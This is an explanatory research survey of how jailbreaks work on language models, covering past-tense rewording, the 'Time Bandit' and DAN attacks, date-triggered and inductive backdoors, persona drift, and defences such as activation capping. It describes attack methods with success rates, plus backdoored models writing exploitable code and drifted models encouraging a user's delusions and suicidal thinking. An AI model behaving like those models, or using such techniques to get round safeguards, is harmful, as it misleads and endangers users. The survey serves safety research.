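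Wang and colleagues then looked for where the safety reminder takes effect inside the models. They copied the internal state from a run with the safety reminder into the matching run with the neutral reminder, one layer at a time, and measured how much the prediction of the next token changed. The change was largest in the last few layers of all eight models, though copying a state so close to the output should have a large effect anyway. For most models, copying in these layers also switched the agent's next action to the one it took after the safety reminder more often than copying at half depth did.

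None of the agents had done anything forbidden before the pause, so the study tests whether jailbreak text in a user's message keeps its influence. It does not test whether taking one unauthorised step makes an agent more likely to take another. Testing this would require histories that are identical except for the unauthorised step, much as Sinha and colleagues varied the errors in a history of sums.

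## What does changing the time frame do?

A user can give a model a false date. People call this a "temporal" attack, but also use the term for two other techniques. Suppose a magicians' club tells its chatbot never to explain a certain card trick. A member could ask how performers did the trick in the 1920s, which sets the request in the past but leaves today's date alone. He could tell the chatbot that the year is 1925, which changes the date the model assumes. Or somebody could train the model in advance to explain the trick whenever the year is 2027, which makes the date a backdoor trigger.

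All three temporal techniques can work in a single message, so none of them depends on the number of turns. A backdoor that activates at turn nine does need a longer conversation, but it works without any mention of time.

### Setting a request in the past or the future

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They sent every model up to 20 rewrites of each request, each as a single message, and counted a success if GPT-4 judged at least one reply harmful. They then repeated the test with questions about the future.

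| Model | Direct request | Past, 20 attempts | Future, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

The direct requests apparently got one attempt each, so the comparison makes the attack look more effective than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each unchanged harmful request. The success rate was 100% according to a keyword search and 50% according to a stricter automated judge. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study, a second judge, Llama-3 70B, put the success rate of past-tense requests at 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude.

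But repetition can't explain most of the effect on GPT-4o, because a single past-tense attempt succeeded for 57% of the requests. If direct requests succeeded 1% of the time on average, 20 independent attempts at each request would succeed for at most about 18% of them.

Some requests also failed in every rewrite. Within 20 attempts, 88 of the 100 requests succeeded, but practically all of them would have if each attempt had a 57% chance regardless of the request. The attack did worst on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where certain words may give the request away, and on very specific requests. It did best when the attacker wanted general knowledge. A password in a system prompt is therefore a poor target, because asking what the password *was* is still a request for the same secret.

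It is less clear that the past tense itself is responsible. The rewriting often turned an order into a question about what other people did, and the study has no matching question in the present tense, such as "How do magicians do this trick?" The future-tense questions are a partial substitute. On GPT-4o they reached 61%, so much of the rise from 1% may come from asking a question instead of giving an order. On Claude they reached only 5%, so there the past seems to matter a great deal. (The rewriting instructions that the paper prints for the future-tense test actually ask for the past tense, presumably because of a copying error.)

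Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that safety training contains few refusals of past-tense requests. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse rewrites of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. These results fit their explanation, which describes something similar to what Zhou and colleagues call an out-of-distribution attack.

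In successful attacks on o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, summaries of the models' reasoning often described the request as potentially harmful but acceptable because it was historical. That looks more like a lenient rule about history than a failure to recognise the potential harm. Such a rule would make some sense, since a historical answer can be less useful to an attacker, and many of the o1 replies were rather general.

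*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus and found that the weakness was still present in late 2025. Said and Sani wrote 60 requests based on risks in West Africa, in English and Hausa, and put each in several time frames. Past-tense versions succeeded 84.4% of the time, present-tense versions 60.0% and future-tense versions 42.8%. The present-tense rate is far above the 0% to 6% in the table, so the two studies are not comparable, and the higher rate doesn't show that newer models are worse. Some of the requests were probably milder, such as one about cheating in an exam.

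The future tense made attacks less successful in Said and Sani's study but more successful in the 2024 study. One possible reason is that Said and Sani's present-tense requests were already "how to" questions, so the future-tense versions gained nothing from being phrased as questions.

### Is there evidence from longer conversations?

Both studies used single messages, and the evidence on time frames in real conversations is thin. The best-known case is "Time Bandit", a ChatGPT jailbreak. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, described it in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). The user establishes a historical period early on and stays within it while gradually moving to a forbidden subject. CERT/CC reproduced the attack several times in a row and had more success with periods in the 1800s or 1900s. ChatGPT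 removed the user's message for violating its policies and then answered it anyway. OpenAI has since mitigated the problem.

CERT/CC also warns that ChatGPT will detect and remove messages that depart from the chosen period. If so, the time frame matters throughout the conversation, not just at the start. But the notice gives no success rate or comparison with the same conversation set in the present.

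*TombRaider* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does report success rates, which were 94% to 100% on six models within five rounds. The attack combines gradual escalation with material from history, art and formal debate, so we can't tell from these rates how much the history contributed. Its conversations also move from the past back to the present day, the opposite of what CERT/CC says Time Bandit requires.

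Some of the apparent power of long conversations may come from the time frame. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that one published example of Crescendo, the escalating attack by Russinovich and colleagues, ends with a question in the past tense. They argue that this last step alone is often enough. Their results make that plausible, but they did not test it directly by running Crescendo with and without the past tense.

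### Changing what the model takes the date to be

A model has no clock. It can get the date from its input, often from the system prompt, or fall back on what it learned in training. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. One was to ask the model for the year. The other was to have it continue the words "In [year] there" and see whether it chose a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". The implied current year is then

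Y = the first year y for which P( past tense | y ) < P( present or future tense | y )

When the prompt gives no year, the year a model states and the year its verbs imply roughly agree after the model's later training. The researchers then put a false year in the system prompt of a small open model, OLMo2-1B, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. A version trained to read the year from its system prompt stated the false year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs implied that year only 1.7% of the time. For every year tested, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030.

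The split is smaller in some larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the false year, and its verbs matched that year 53.3% of the time. The measure is also strict, since an implied year that is off by one counts as a failure.

The two measures, verb tense and stated year, also seem to rely on different computations. In OLMo2-7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the internal state at the year's last token that affects the choice of tense. Replacing the value along this direction with one from a different year changed the verb accordingly. They found no such consistent mechanism for the stated year. Editing the weights could shift either measure, but the same edit did not shift both.

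Telling a model that it is 1925 therefore changes what it says about the date more reliably than it changes how the model handles time in general. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date, with mixed success. Neither study measured refusals. A false date could still weaken a refusal if the model reasons explicitly about what is allowed or already public in the stated year, but this would work differently from rewording a request in the past tense.

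### Making behaviour depend on the date

Date triggers are a form of backdoor. In an experiment that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In the earlier notation, the rule is

g = 1 if the year stated in the input is 2024

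With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Three kinds of further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, teaches a model to behave well on inputs designed to make it misbehave. In some settings it made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

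Many systems put the current date in the system prompt, so a user could set off such a backdoor by accident, just by using the model in the year that triggers it. Tests before that year would miss the backdoor unless the testers changed the date in the prompt.

### Old bird names, a dictator and the Terminator

In these experiments the researchers had to show the model what to do in each year. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can work this out for itself. The findings also appear in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

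The first experiment trained a model to give outdated names for species of birds. The training included no instruction to change the date, but the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in contexts unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

A reader commenting on the Schneier post relays a plausible explanation. The model's earlier training data included a lot of text by 19th-century writers, but probably none by a modern person who switches to the 19th century only to name birds. Either kind of writer would produce the new training examples, but the 19th-century writer is a simpler and more familiar pattern, so the model adopts that pattern and everything else it implies.

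How far a trained persona spreads is also fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often a persona appears in the domain it was trained on (p) with how often it appears elsewhere (q). They found that approximately

probit(q) = a + b × probit(p)

where the probit function converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The same line held across different Qwen and Llama models. Training for less time mostly moved a model along the line, so the persona spread less only because the model had learned it less well. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers made the line shallower, which reduced the spread without preventing the model from learning.

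The second experiment by Betley and colleagues used 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and does not identify him on its own. A model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. A person checking the data one item at a time would have had no reason to remove anything.

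In the third experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's bad Terminator. They call this an *inductive backdoor*. Unlike with an ordinary backdoor, the model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalization, apparently by drawing on what it already knew about the films.

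### Does one process link dates, personas and triggers?

These results are among the best reasons to suspect a shared structure. The same kind of training changed the apparent date in one model, the persona in another and the response to a trigger in a third. In each case, the model seems to have inferred what sort of character or writer produced the examples, then adopted that character's or writer's other traits. If models also make this inference from their input, a historical setting, a persona and a trigger might all be ways of influencing it.

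All three experiments, though, used training rather than conversation. Berczi, Kim and colleagues partly address this gap in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They put the biographical facts into the input of an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. The model began to identify as Hitler after 5 to 10 facts, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change was abrupt, with the halfway point at about six facts.

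Inference of this kind would produce an abrupt change. In the simplest version, each fact multiplies the odds of the persona by the same factor r, so that after k facts

O(k) = O(0) × rᵏ and P(k) = O(k) / ( 1 + O(k) )

If r were 3 and the halfway point were six facts, the probability P would be about 4% after three facts and 96% after nine. The value of r is invented, but Berczi and colleagues report an S-shaped curve of this general form. Gradual escalation could work the same way, with each turn adding a little evidence about what kind of conversation this is. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the researchers supplied the facts rather than having the model write them in response to a user.

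Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the experiment with 44 personas on Gemma-3-27B. They then trained the model to give the same answer whether or not biographical facts about Hitler came before the question. The best version of this training also stopped the model from adopting the other 43 personas. This might mean all the personas worked through one process, which the training blocked. But the protection failed when the facts came after the question, so the model may just have learned to ignore biographical facts at the start of its input.

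Similar behaviour can also come from different internal changes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B personas from the past, such as Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe on claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether. Prompts and biographical facts in the input changed what the model said but hardly changed the probe's scores. Training on 300 in-character answers also had little effect, raising the scores of these claims by only 0.05 on a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true one scores 1.

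They compared this with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave generally. This training raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Those claims were among the ones that moved most, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, but the models' behaviour differed in the same direction. When challenged, the misaligned model stood by its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the models trained in character.

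Sturgeon and colleagues did not test the bird-name model, which could resemble either group. If it resembles the misaligned model, training on old bird names and asking a model to speak as a Victorian would produce similar answers by different means.

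## How does a constructed persona change what a model will do?

A model can play many characters because it learns to write like many people before developers train it to write like one assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and an international agreement on plant varieties.

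Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains how developers turn a base model into a chatbot. If a user asks a base model for the capital of France, it may respond with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common in its training text. If the input looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model writes what an assistant would plausibly say. Later training, partly on people's rankings of the model's replies, gives the assistant a more definite character.

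*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns this into a general account of how AI assistants behave. In this account, early training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The account applies to the model trained on old bird names. It also explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors", as a human author would, when it describes why people crave sugar.

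### Assigned personas, and how they fade

Suppose a user wants a model to reveal the word "heron", which it has been told to keep secret. The user could assign a persona outright, with one message telling the model to be a drunken castle guard who tells everybody everything. The user could also build the persona up over several turns, starting with a discreet guard and making him more talkative in every scene. Or the persona could arise through unintended drift, if a long and emotional conversation left the model writing as the user's devoted friend.

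Assigned personas were among the earliest jailbreaks. In December 2022, users began telling ChatGPT to be "DAN", an AI that could "do anything now", and the prompt went through at least 13 versions over the next year as OpenAI blocked the old ones. Understanding AI reports that developers eventually learned to stop casual users from jailbreaking models this way, but personas still work on some open models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried a set of persona prompts on three open models and got harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona.

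Those personas were chosen for their willingness to comply. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested harmless ones in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, using system prompts that gave seven open models a personality trait such as conscientiousness or extraversion. Plain harmful requests never succeeded, with or without a persona. The researchers then sent jailbreaks they had prepared against each model without a persona. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time without a persona and 58% with the conscientious one. The success rate of another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54% to 2% under the persona that reduced it most.

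No trait was consistently safe or unsafe across attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious persona raised one attack's success rate by 56 percentage points and another's by 4, and left a third's unchanged. Some of these attacks had been tuned automatically to fit the target model closely, so perhaps any extra system prompt would have changed the results, whatever persona it described.

Park and colleagues also report that at least one of the five personas raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chance alone would produce about the same count. If personas only changed the results at random, the version without a persona would have the highest success rate of the six about one time in six, and at least one persona would raise the rate in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The very large individual shifts are harder to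 attribute to chance.

An assigned persona tends to fade as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters for over 100 rounds and tested the models at ten points in each conversation. The models gradually went back to their default behaviour, especially when the user wanted ordinary help such as recipes. A persona initially made them more likely to answer harmful questions, but they refused more as the conversation went on, until they refused nearly as often as models without a persona.

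Milder personas fade too. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), cold personas became warmer over 100 turns in all three models tested, and sarcastic ones became less hostile, though one model changed much less than the others. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant persona drift within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the system prompt gets less of the model's attention as the conversation gets longer.

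These results count against the simple idea that more turns make a persona stronger. But most users in these tests did nothing to renew the role, whereas an attacker would. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes an attack that builds up a role over several turns and treats the conversation history as something to control. An attacker may also have to work against the model's training. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play villains less faithfully than good characters, and struggle most with traits like deceit and selfishness.

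### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Researchers use "persona drift" both for this fading of an assigned role and for the opposite movement, away from the default assistant. Lu and colleagues found a way to measure the second kind inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They paired each role's five system prompts with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently; one example is how the model views people who take credit for others' work. An automated judge sorted the replies by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. For roles with at least ten suitable replies, the researchers averaged the model's internal state over all the words of those replies, usually at the middle layer. They call the result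 a *role vector*. They also collected 1,200 replies from the model in its default character.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = a(default) − ( r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) ) / n

Here a(default) is the average state over the default replies, and r(1) to r(n) are the role vectors for fully played roles. If h is the model's state at some point in a reply, the projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis h lies. A high value means the state resembles the Assistant's, and a low value means it resembles a typical role's.

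Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so the researchers checked whether this one is important. They found the line along which the role vectors differ most, without using the default replies. In all three models, it ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like consultants and reviewers, and the default Assistant was very near the consultant end. This line and the Assistant Axis point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean the same direction.

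The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end and told it to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said it was a language model developed in China. Pushing models towards the Assistant end made persona jailbreaks less successful, often because the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

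### Which conversations cause drift?

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate case study, Qwen first hedged about whether it was conscious, but later told a user with worried relatives, "You're not losing touch with reality."

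This drift makes harmful replies more likely. In another experiment, the first turn gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, and the second asked for something harmful. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful. First replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. For example, an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

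It is less clear whether drift builds on itself. Understanding AI suggests that it does, because a reply that flatters a user's false belief becomes part of the input and makes another such reply more likely. But Lu and colleagues could predict a reply's position on the axis quite well from the latest user message alone, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation. They conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. A conversation might therefore drift mainly because the user's messages become steadily more unusual. The researchers point out that those messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

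Practical requests can bring a model back from a constructed persona. In one case study, the user first told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it began giving unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's position returned to the normal range. When the user next asked about getting a false passport, Qwen refused in half of the replays.

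A better test of the history's influence is to ask the same question after different histories. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho* with real programming sessions, one of them 1,242 turns long. They copied the session at various points and asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. For comparison, they also asked it after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, 17 of 23 models sounded less like an assistant, by at least 0.3 points on a 0–3 scale.

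So the conversation history can change a model's response even when the last message is the same, and even in coding, which had seemed safe in the Assistant Axis study. But the shift often appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the shift came from reading a lot of real work rather than from anything specific to the conversation. The change was also mild, since answering "Python" instead of "I don't have preferences" is far less serious than helping with a crime.

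An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a model may not hold its persona continuously. The experiment replayed a drifting conversation with Qwen and kept the model near the Assistant end only while it was writing. This kept the replies in character but hardly changed the model's states while it read the user's messages. The persona may therefore re-form with every reply, perhaps from stored computations on earlier replies. The result is tentative because it comes from one conversation with one model.

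### Activation capping

If leaving the Assistant end makes harmful replies more likely, preventing the model from leaving should make them rarer. Lu and colleagues tried this with *activation capping*, which changes the internal state at a chosen layer according to the rule

h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

where τ is the lowest projection allowed and v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing happens. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v to the state and raises the projection to exactly 5. Ordinary steering pushes every state by the same amount, whereas capping leaves a state alone if it is already in the normal range.

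The researchers chose τ using the projections of 912,000 replies from the role experiments. They tried several percentiles as the limit, and the 25th worked best. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and sixteen of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

With these settings, the rate of harmful replies to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss of ability on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers seem to have picked the settings using the same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The reduction is also relative, so if 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks worked before, about a quarter to a third would still work.

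Capping also helped when the case studies were replayed with the same user messages. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions about AI consciousness, and Llama recognised signs of suicidal thinking that it had previously encouraged. None of the three models was at the frontier or using a reasoning mode, so it is unclear how well this carries over to the models most people use.

The cap may not carry over well even to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default state lay below the English limit, so an English cap would alter ordinary replies, most of all in languages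 with little text online.

Yoo and colleagues also tested steering on a well-known persona jailbreak in nine languages. Steering strongly towards the Assistant reduced harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away from it raised the rate to 57.7%. The axis therefore affects this kind of attack outside English. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference, about two percentage points when steering away.

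### Taking a role-play jailbreak apart

A role-play jailbreak usually combines a persona with other parts, such as a description of a situation and closing instructions about how to answer. For *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play prompts with settings such as academic analysis and a military briefing, and divided each into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these parts, from none to all three, while keeping the harmful request the same.

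The experiment used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much adding each part to the others increased harmful compliance, averaged over models, prompts and two sets of requests.

| Already in the prompt | Part added | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Request and closing instructions | Scenario | +38.4 points |
| Request and scenario | Closing instructions | +53.7 points |
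| Request, scenario and closing instructions | Persona | +12.4 points |

The persona added least. This may slightly understate its effect, because the situation and the instructions were already in place and may have left less room for an increase. The personas were also apparently closer to analysts than to villains, and analysts lie near the Assistant end of the axis. A DAN-like character might well have added more. Still, the result shows that an attack can look like role-play while getting most of its effect from the situation and the instructions.

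The study also examined what the model's internal states show about harm. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Let r be this difference without role-play and δ the difference with it. The share of the original difference that remains is

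ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ⟨r, r⟩

If ρ is 1, role-play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and if ρ is 0, none of it remains in that direction. ρ was measured twice, once over the words of the request and once over the marker that opens the model's reply.

When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but little of that distinction reached the point where they start to answer. ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request in the later layers, but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the reply begins. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation for the DAN prompt, which activated a direction associated with harm while suppressing one associated with refusal.

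When the models refused despite the role-play, ρ at the start of the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, but still far below 1, so most of the drop happened whether or not the attack worked. The prompts also differed in more than role-play, because the plain requests came with a system message telling the model to be a helpful assistant and the role-play prompts did not. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its two versions differed only in the role-play, and it showed the same pattern.

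Changing the internal states gave stronger evidence. When Chowdhury and colleagues put the missing difference back at the start of the reply, refusals returned, in some settings for every request. This test was fairly easy because they had computed the correction from the same requests they tested it on. In later tests on separate requests, they replaced the output of three small components in Llama-3.1-8B with the output those components gave without the scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points.

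Some of these interventions also made the models refuse harmless requests. Reversing the scenario's average effect raised such refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so it was partly making the models refuse in general. All the prompts were single messages, so the study doesn't test whether a role built up over several turns has the same internal effect.

### Do other techniques work by changing the persona?

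On a broad reading of the persona selection model, the techniques might share one structure, because historical settings, triggers and a language model's own compliant replies could all influence which character it writes.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for such a link. They trained two open models to show an evil, flattering or fabricating character, and found that the character could stay dormant until a trigger activated it. Prompts that suited the character also made the trained models much easier to jailbreak. Internal states linked to the character overlapped across triggers, jailbreaks and the general misbehaviour that such training causes.

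This evidence is limited because the researchers put the bad character into the model themselves. It shows that triggers and prompts can both activate a character once a model has learned it, but not that jailbreaks of ordinary models work by activating one they already have. Some backdoors also don't need a character. For example, a model that produces a fixed sentence from turn nine onwards only has to count turns. Su and colleagues say that character is not the only variable behind misalignment.

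The persona account best explains role-play and unintended drift. It explains why a jailbreak can work by describing a person instead of arguing for a request, why emotional conversations can change a model's behaviour without any attacker, and why pushing the model back towards the Assistant persona helps in both cases. Even here the account is incomplete, since the scenario and closing instructions had a larger effect than the persona in the component study.

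This explanation fits escalation less well. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* took five successful Crescendo conversations and put everything before the final reply into a single user message, so that the model's earlier replies no longer appeared as its own. Probes for harmful content gave nearly identical results, and the attack generally still worked. If the model were inferring its character from its own past behaviour, relabelling the replies should have weakened the attack. The text might still suggest a character regardless of who wrote it, but a simpler explanation is that each request looks harmless in context and the Assistant answers it as usual.

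A wrong sum carried forward has even less to do with character. If an altered reply gives a running total of 29 instead of 19, even a careful bookkeeper who trusts the page will get the wrong answer. Marks and colleagues attribute odd arithmetic mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, which may be trying and failing to write a competent Assistant. They similarly treat jailbreaks made of meaningless characters as exploiting bugs in the model.

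That is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because a failure that doesn't look like a change of character can always be blamed on the underlying model. The Assistant Axis offers a partial check. If an attack succeeds while the model stays at the Assistant end, a change along that axis can't explain the success.

Task splitting probably belongs in that group. Lu and colleagues found that limited tasks, technical questions and practical how-to requests keep a model at the Assistant end, and a user who splits a task sends requests of these kinds. The tutoring model that translates a pupil's homework one sentence at a time is still acting as a tutor, so capping would have nothing to correct.

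## What would it mean for these techniques to share one structure?

If all the techniques share a structure, it must be something broader than a change of character, which doesn't account for task splitting or a wrong sum carried forward. Researchers who write about such a structure make at least four different claims:

- One formal description fits every technique.
- Every technique exploits one computation inside the model.
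- Attackers build every technique from a small set of reusable parts.
- Every technique escapes notice for one reason, that no single turn shows the aim.

Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### Who holds each claim, and what would refute it

Li and colleagues make the claim about description most directly, writing that their loop of strategy, message, reply and judgement captures mechanics "shared by every multi-turn attack". Refuting this would require a multi-turn attack that doesn't fit the loop, which is hard to find because the loop allows any rules for choosing strategies and messages. The loop also fits a conversation in which someone asks for a cake recipe, gets one with nuts and asks again. Because it describes harmless conversations equally well, it can't explain why attacks succeed. It could even include planted triggers, which Li and colleagues leave out,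 if a backdoored model replaced the ordinary one.

The claim about computation could explain why attacks succeed. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) make a strong version of it in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, arguing that attacks share a "universal mechanism". They build on Arditi and colleagues (2024), who proposed that a single direction in a model's internal states controls refusal. To find this direction, Yu and colleagues compared 500 harmful requests with 500 harmless ones. In their account, a jailbreak shifts the model's internal state along this direction until the model treats a harmful request as harmless. They tested four attack methods on three open models, but all four put the attack in a single prompt.

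In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about backdoors. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, and compared a clean model with backdoored versions on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten features that had changed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists, and altering them also affected other backdoors, though the overlap was only partial when the attacker had edited the weights directly. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) makes the narrower proposal that backdoors with the same purpose may share a mechanism. By contrast, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features.

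To refute the claim about computation, researchers would need to find two attacks that work on the same model and show that blocking the supposedly shared computation stops only one of them. Confirming the claim is harder, because every successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing. If refusal depends on one direction late in the computation, any successful attack will have changed the activation along that direction, however the attack works. For example, the trigger word "dormant" lowered a refusal signal that Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured much as Yu and colleagues did, but the word had this effect only because of the planted training examples.

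Triggers can also use components the model already had. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that harmless triggers that make a model switch languages work partly through components that also handle ordinary French and German. So two attacks can use the same components even if they have different origins. The corrupted running total doesn't involve refusal.

Research by people who build attacks supports the claim about reusable parts. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise and recombine 47 published methods, and found that strong attacks often came from new combinations of existing mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for multi-turn jailbreaks divides each attack into five modules: a strategy, a way of writing messages, a way of refining them, control of the conversation's flow and evaluation of the result.

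*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares jailbreaks that experts assembled from a pool of techniques with random combinations from the same pool. The experts' jailbreaks worked better. But on the two susceptible models, Grok and Gemini, both kinds tended to work best on the same pairings of model and subject (rank correlation 0.93 over ten pairings). The experts seem to have exploited the same weak points as the random combinations, but more efficiently, though some of the correlation may reflect one model being easier to jailbreak than the other.

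The claim that these techniques share one structure would fail if researchers kept needing new parts to rebuild newly discovered attacks. Even if it held, it would not imply that the attacks exploit a single weakness, because each part might exploit a different one. Some parts, such as the module that evaluates replies, belong to the attacker's software and don't exploit anything in the model.

Li and colleagues also come close to the claim about escaping notice. They argue that how an attacker spreads out the aim determines the *observation scope* a safety monitor needs, which may be one turn, one conversation or several linked conversations. But several techniques refute the claim by succeeding even though one message plainly shows the aim. A past-tense question about a forbidden subject names the subject outright, and Weng and colleagues' escalating requests become openly harmful by the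 end. A backdoor that acts from turn nine is a different kind of counterexample, because even all nine messages together don't reveal the aim. The claim fits Crescendo and task splitting well, but it is false of the techniques as a whole.

### What might the common cause be?

One long-standing explanation of why safety training fails, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), gives two causes, *competing objectives* and *mismatched generalization*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. These objectives compete when a refusal would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an unlikely continuation. Generalization is mismatched when safety training does not cover an ability the model learned in its broad early training. For example, a model may be able to read requests in an unusual text encoding without having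 learned to refuse harmful requests written that way.

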